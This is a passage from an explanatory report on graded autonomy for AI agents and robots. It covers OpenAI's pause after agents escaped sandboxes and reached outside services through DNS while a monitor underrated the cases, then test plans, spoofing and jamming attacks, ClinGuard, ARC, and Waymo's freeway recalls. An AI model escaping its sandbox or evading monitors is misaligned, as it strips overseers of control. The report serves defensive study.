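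The monitor detected this attempt after about 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Mediafax. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had described a rule that its teams should pause flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

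OpenAI also found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS. The monitor had underrated the severity of some of these cases. Some alerts had been misread because agents that reached an outside service but didn't get the information they were looking for appeared not to have reached it at all.

OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October. The 11 days in the title are counted from the incident, but Condon dates the decision to halt training to 25 September or later. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and repaired the flaws they found.

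The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Both responses began with a stop, but they differed in how much stopped and what had to happen before work resumed. Returning a model to work with limited access and closer monitoring suits a fault in that model's behaviour, provided that the barriers around it hold and the monitor can detect the fault. If the fault is in the barriers, the monitor or the means of stopping the model, a broad pause is more suitable, because every milder mode relies on them. After 20 September, closer monitoring alone would have depended on a monitor that had underrated similar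 cases. The same test casts some doubt on the July decision, because that model had also escaped its sandbox and the changes OpenAI listed did not include a stronger sandbox.

A broad pause also stops agents that have done nothing wrong, so it should cover only the agents that share the fault. If the grocery company's agent sends one wrong refund, the company can take away that agent's spending rights. But if the software that enforces the spending limits fails, the company should pause every agent that uses it.

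### ClinGuard: lowering authority automatically

A system that lowers an agent's authority automatically could avoid the delay of September's manual stop. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose one in *ClinGuard* for hospital coordination, such as finding a place in a nursing facility for a patient who is ready to leave. A language model drafts each step, and a separate program checks it against a fixed copy of the patient's data and the hospital's written rules. The program can approve the step, send it back for revision, refuse it or refer it to a person.

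ClinGuard grants authority separately for each type of task. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. Approved actions run through connections that have only the permissions needed. Each action also has a plan for reversing it, which a hold procedure could use. ClinGuard would monitor delays, blocked unsafe actions and differences between patient groups. In response, an automatic circuit breaker would reduce what the agent may do.

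Wu and colleagues have run parts of the system on records of past patients, but never in live care. They do not claim to have shown any benefit for safety, effectiveness or workload, and they propose a pilot at Duke University. A pilot would need to measure how often the system lowers authority needlessly and how often it does so too late.

It would also need to check whether clinicians are still reading the decisions. The design triggers a review of a threshold when staff override too many of its decisions, but a low override rate may mean either that the decisions are good or that staff have stopped reading them, as many of the Claude Code testers apparently had. Staged errors, like those for the grocery robot's operators, would help to distinguish the two.

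## Testing the modes and restoring authority

The grocery robot's designer can test much of her mode logic before the robot operates around the public. Her mode table permits nine transitions and forbids three, and a tester can attempt all twelve.

### A test plan

| Test | What the tester does | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted transitions | Creates the entry condition for each of the nine | It enters the right mode and the operator's screen shows it |
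| Forbidden transitions | Commands a robot on hold to resume full autonomy, for example | It refuses and logs the command |
| Single faults | Disables each of the six functions in every mode | It ends in a mode that does not need the lost function |
| Paired faults | Disables two functions, in both orders | It ends in a mode that needs neither |
| Slow or absent operator | Answers after 29 seconds, after 31 seconds and never | It ignores the late answer and holds position |
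| Long hold | Leaves it on hold on a slope with a low battery | Its brakes and lights last until the crew arrives |

Testing a fault in each of six functions in each of four modes takes 24 runs. Testing two faults in sequence adds 120 runs, because six functions give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs in each mode. At ten minutes each, the 144 runs take 24 hours, and the team has to repeat some of them in rain and in the dark. Simulation can cover most of the switching logic, but the team needs a real robot to test wet brakes and a weak data link.

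The order of two faults can matter. A robot that loses track of its position switches to supervised control, and if the link then fails, it stops. If the link fails first, the robot is already travelling unsupervised at 2 km/h when it loses track of its position. It should stop then too, but poorly written software might keep it moving until the ten-minute limit for that mode runs out.

Late answers are dangerous because the street has changed. Suppose the operator approves a crossing after 25 seconds and the network delays her message by ten. It arrives at 35 seconds, when the gap she saw in the traffic has gone. The robot should therefore measure the 30-second limit by its own clock and discard any answer that arrives later.

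A mode change can also fail halfway, leaving the robot in one mode while the screen shows another. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, treats each physical operation as a transaction. The software simulates the operation, checks it against safety limits, carries it out and confirms the resulting state, aborting if any step fails. The grocery robot's software could include the same confirmation step, so that the operator's screen changes only when the robot reports its new mode. The tester can check this by cutting the link after the command is sent but before the robot reports back.

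The test of a long hold needs to last as long as a real one could. A crew sets out after a robot has held position for 15 minutes, but in the snow example the last robot waited 20 hours. If its lights and radio draw 15 watts, it needs 300 watt-hours in reserve for a wait that long. If its brakes need electricity to grip, a robot on a slope will roll away when the battery runs out.

### What to record

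| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Missed downgrades | The robot kept its authority after the entry condition for a lower mode had arisen |
| Needless downgrades | The robot gave up authority although it could have continued safely |
| Time in each mode | Hours, separately for each place and type of weather |
| Failed handbacks | Requests with a late answer, a wrong answer or none |
| Harm while stopped | Collisions with the stationary robot, falls, blocked pavements and delays to emergency crews |

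Missed downgrades are the hardest to count in service, because nothing marks them in the log. To estimate their number, the team can review a random sample of recordings. If it watches 50 hours out of 5,000 and finds two missed downgrades, the best estimate for the whole period is 200, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 720. Injecting faults gives a more reliable estimate, because the tester knows when each fault began.

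Recording how long a robot spends in each mode reveals whether it is safe only because it rarely works as intended. A robot that spends 60 percent of its hours at 2 km/h may have a clean safety record, but its designer has in effect built a slower machine. Harm that occurs while the robot is stopped should be recorded alongside crashes that occur while it is moving. Otherwise a team could improve its crash figures by making the robot stop more often in bad places.

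### Downgrades that somebody triggers on purpose

An attacker can imitate any condition that lowers a system's authority. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Interference with satellite navigation has grounded drones or sent them off course, in war zones and elsewhere. A thief could throw a blanket over the robot's scanner to steal the groceries.

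An attacker may instead want to prevent a necessary downgrade. Jamming drowns out a satellite signal, so the receiver usually detects the loss and the system can respond. False signals that imitate the real ones are more dangerous, because the receiver reports its position as valid and the system keeps its authority while it drifts off its route. An attacker can also block the data link so that an operator's command to hold never arrives.

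Graded authority changes what an attacker can gain. A successful attack always stops a binary robot but may only slow a graded one. However, the graded robot has more triggers to attack, and a lower mode may help the attacker more than a stop would. For example, the grocery robot travels slowly and cannot call for help when it loses its link, which makes it easier for an attacker to follow it into a quiet street. An attack on many robots at once would also fill the operators' queue, as the San Francisco power cut did.

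The test plan should include a covered scanner, a jammed link, a false position and a replayed command. Most countries forbid jamming in the open, so testers run the radio tests in a shielded room or feed the false signals in by cable.

### Defences

An independent signal is one that the same attack does not affect. The grocery robot can compare its satellite position with the distance its wheels have turned. At 6 km/h it covers about 17 metres in ten seconds, so a satellite position that has moved 60 metres in that time is wrong. An attacker who shifts the position by a few centimetres per second would pass this check for a long time. The robot can catch this drift by comparing its satellite position with landmarks that its cameras recognise, such as shop fronts on its map.

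A robot must be able to verify who sent a mode command. The control centre can sign each command with a secret key and include the robot's identity, the time and a serial number, so that nobody can record a command and resend it later. Public authorities now need an authenticated channel too. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials may order a company to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes. An impostor with access to that channel could clear a district of driverless cars, and someone who blocked it could leave the cars in the way of fire engines.

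A hand signal does not prove that the person giving it is a police officer. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a driverless car should do if the person who waves it through a red light is not an officer. One answer is to require less proof for a signal that reduces the car's authority than for one that extends it. The car would stop for anybody who raises a hand, but would ask remote staff before driving through a red light at a stranger's signal. This makes pranks easier, though each prank requires a person in the road and stops only one car.

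A signal to stop should also last until somebody cancels it, even if the system can no longer see the person who gave it. One of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The designer can apply the same principle to the link by making full autonomy expire unless the control centre keeps renewing it. Blocking the link can then only lower the robot's authority. However, jamming will always slow the robot down, which is tolerable only if the lower mode is safe.

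A system should be able to stay stopped without relying on the sensor under attack. The grocery robot's parking brakes hold it still without position data, cameras or a communications link. But the robot is supposed to clear the road before it stops, and it needs its cameras to do that, so an attacker who blinds them halfway across can strand it there. The control centre should send somebody immediately when a robot stops in a road without warning.

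### Losing authority quickly and regaining it slowly

Delaying a downgrade is more dangerous than delaying the return of authority, because it risks a collision rather than just some lost deliveries. Hysteresis accounts for this difference by using separate thresholds for downgrading and restoring authority. A single failure is also usually more informative than a single success.

Suppose the designer initially puts the probability that the scanner has a loose cable at 1 percent. A scanner with this fault fails in one minute out of ten, and a healthy one in one minute out of 1,000. A minute with a failure is therefore 100 times more likely if the cable is loose, so observing one raises the probability of a loose cable to about 50 percent. A minute without a failure lowers the probability only slightly, because even a faulty scanner works in nine minutes out of ten. It takes about 44 such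 minutes to bring the probability back to 1 percent.

Who should approve the return depends on why the machine lost its authority.

| Reason for the downgrade | Who approves the return | What that person needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| A passing condition, such as a shower | The operator | Normal readings for the minimum time |
| A broken part | A technician | A test of the new part and a supervised trip |
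| A software fault | An engineer who did not write the repair | A new series of trials |
| A suspected attack | Security staff | How the attacker got in, and proof that the way is closed |
| Danger to the public | The regulator | Evidence that outsiders can check |

The operator should not approve restoring the robot's authority after a software fault, because she sees one robot on one street and cannot tell whether the repair works elsewhere. The team that wrote the repair knows the software but is not impartial, because it wants the repair to have worked. Some changes need more than one approval. In January 2026, after California's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved a larger operating domain, Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve the company's safety plan.

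Authority can be restored in stages. According to a California State Assembly document, California restored the test permit of the driverless car company Pony.ai in 2022, after a software error had led to a crash, but required a safety driver in the car. This gave the company less authority than it had held before. The state then suspended the permit again over the company's drivers, which shows that a supervised mode can also fail because of its supervisors.

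### How many clean trials are enough

The grocery robot should act alone only while its probability of error is below 0.0056, the threshold derived earlier from the costs of errors and requests. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *p*, the designer needs this chance to be at most 5 percent:

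(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The unrounded threshold is 5/900, so the robot needs about 540 trials without an error. If it makes any errors, it needs more trials.

| Errors observed | Trials needed for the same confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 540 |
| 1 | 850 |
| 2 | 1,130 |

A robot that is only slightly better than the threshold will usually fail the error-free version of the test. With a true error rate of 0.003, it has a 20 percent chance of completing 540 clean trials, and even at 0.001 its chance is only 58 percent. The designer has to choose the number of trials in advance. If she restarts after each error until the robot produces a clean run, a robot exactly at the threshold is more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts.

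The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the robot makes ten crossings a day for 54 days, and success depends on the weather, which is the same for all ten. The 540 crossings then provide little more evidence than 54 independent trials, and the designer can claim only that the error rate is below about 5.6 percent. She would do better to spread the trials over many junctions, days and robots.

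The robot can collect this evidence before it regains any authority. Under supervised control, each crossing it proposes can count as a trial, whether or not the operator approves it. But if reviewers miss a tenth of the errors, as the careful operator in the cost calculation did, the required number of trials rises to 600, and if they miss half, it rises to 1,080.

Even a successful series supports only a modest claim about the average over the tested crossings. The robot could still fail often at one junction. The series also provides very little evidence about rare disasters. To show with the same confidence that the robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million crossings, the company would need three million crossings without a serious injury.

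### Why a change restarts the count

The 540 trials tested one version of the software in one set of conditions. A new version may fix one error and introduce another. A new town may have features the robot has never encountered, such as tram tracks or crossings without signals.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows why a repair needs its own trials. The cars stopped for a bus but drove on too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and Waymo installed new software across the fleet in November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair. Without the number of buses the cars met, nobody outside the company can tell whether the violation rate fell.

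If testing restarts from zero after each update, one robot making 30 crossings a day needs 18 days to complete 540 trials, so a company that updates its software every two weeks would never finish with a single robot. It can update less often, share the trials among several robots, or keep some of the old evidence. Brake tests remain valid if the brakes and their software have not changed. Running the new software on old recordings will reveal some errors that have come back, but the pedestrians in a recording cannot react to a move that the old version never made.

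### Earned authority: the ARC proposal

A few proposals turn these principles into formal rules. The competence-aware system described earlier gains authority based on its supervisor's responses, but its developers tested it in simulation. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a more extensive framework, Autonomous Robotics Compliance, which combines a safety test of the AI model, an independent certificate for the whole robot, and a permission to work. Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site, so a robot that may deliver meals alone in one care home has to start again in another.

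Permissions range from A0 (remote control) to A5 (unlimited autonomy), which the rules do not yet allow for any robot. A robot that physically helps people cannot rise above A2 and needs live supervision. Evidence from a care home does not count towards permission to work in a private house. A robot that keeps learning on site can reach A3 at most, and one with fixed software can reach A4.

To move from supervised work at A2 to conditional autonomy at A3, a meal-delivery robot in a care home would need:

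- at least 400 supervised hours in that task at that site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of its own behaviour
- a correct response to at least 98 percent of exceptions
- no unresolved near miss or injury

When an exception occurs, the robot should secure anything it is holding, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait, in that order. A robot that no longer meets its conditions automatically loses one level of authority. An injury that needs treatment cancels the permission.

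These rules drop authority quickly and return it slowly, but they require too little evidence to show that a robot meets their thresholds. At 0.25 per 100 hours, a robot may need one intervention in 400 hours and still pass. By the rule of three, even 400 hours without an intervention show only that the rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Showing that it is below 0.25 takes 1,200 hours without an intervention, or 150 eight-hour days. Showing a 98 percent success rate in handling exceptions takes 150 exceptions without a failure. A good robot may not meet that many, so testers would have to stage some.

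An inattentive supervisor would also lower the intervention rate, so testers need staged errors here too, like those proposed for the grocery robot's operators.

Nobody has yet shown that the framework works. It is presented in a company preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its care-home case is an illustration. Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as unvalidated proposals. They hope to calibrate the thresholds with data from a Nordic research programme on robots in care homes, but they had not yet begun discussions with the programme.

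### Waymo's freeway service in 2026

The longest public record of an autonomous system losing authority, regaining it and losing it again concerns Waymo's driverless taxis on American freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers events up to June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes from a second filing, which covers events since October.

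| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | On six occasions, cars pass closure signs and enter planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles. |
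| 16 to 29 June | The vehicles receive new software. Freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes in at least eight more incidents. |
| 6 November | Waymo changes where its cars may drive, to keep them away from closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere. |
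| 19 November | Waymo files another recall for closed lanes, and one for hand signals at junctions. |

Passenger rides in the San Francisco area lagged slightly behind the software. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported on 30 July that rides there would resume within days.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and one that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the cars behind them.

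The state dates the three-car incident to 5 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). But Waymo told the federal regulator that three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, a date also given in Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. These may be two incidents or one with a wrong date. If there was one incident and the state's date is right, it happened before the change of 6 November and does not show that the change failed. Either way, the June repair failed, since at least eight incidents came after it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents since October.

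The June software was a graded response that made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Both measures depend on the car recognising the roadworks, and failing to recognise them was part of the original fault. The earlier mitigations were also narrow. They addressed planned closures in Phoenix, but in May the cars entered closed lanes in a different way, partly because the software gave other hazards priority over the cones.

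Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly, so the 11 incidents cannot establish an error rate. One entry per 100 closures would be much more alarming than one per 100,000. A decision to return to the freeway should be based on the error rate, measured separately for planned closures, unplanned closures and police operations.

### Authority withdrawn by road type

The state modified Waymo's permit and left the rest of its service running, whereas in 2023 it had suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 15 metropolitan areas. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (WFTV, 2026) counts 13 areas rather than 15. Fully autonomous city rides continue in every area, while Waymo still tests the same software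 on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

This restriction makes sense if the danger depends on the road. A car at 105 km/h has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 40 km/h, and road workers on a freeway have little protection from it. The restriction also keeps most of the service running, although Koopman told the *New York Times*, as WFTV reports, that airport trips are a large part of the business Waymo stands to lose. He called the restriction "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". In Cruise's case, the state also distrusted the company's evidence, a concern that applied on every road.

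A road restriction works less well if the car's weakness is failing to follow temporary instructions. The second November recall concerned officers directing traffic at junctions, and the school bus violations also happened on ordinary streets. Lower speeds make these errors less dangerous but do not prevent them. Restrictions can also be based on factors other than road type. After an empty car encountered a flooded road in April 2026, Waymo limited its cars by weather and map, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

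A repair also has to account for people who move cones. If the cars leave any lane with cones in it, a prankster can close a freeway to them with a few cones. Road agencies' lists of planned closures provide an independent check, but they don't include emergency closures. When the cones and the list conflict, the car should go by the cones, slow down and ask for help.

California will lift the freeway restriction once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department's statement contains no required number of trials or maximum error rate. The department could require the cars to pass a set number of closures without error under supervision, then allow driverless trips without passengers before rides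 resume.

In late November 2026, both the California restriction and the national suspension were still in force. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the closed-lane recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo had finished the hand-signal update on 6 November but was still working on the closed-lane update, and had not said when it would return to the freeway.
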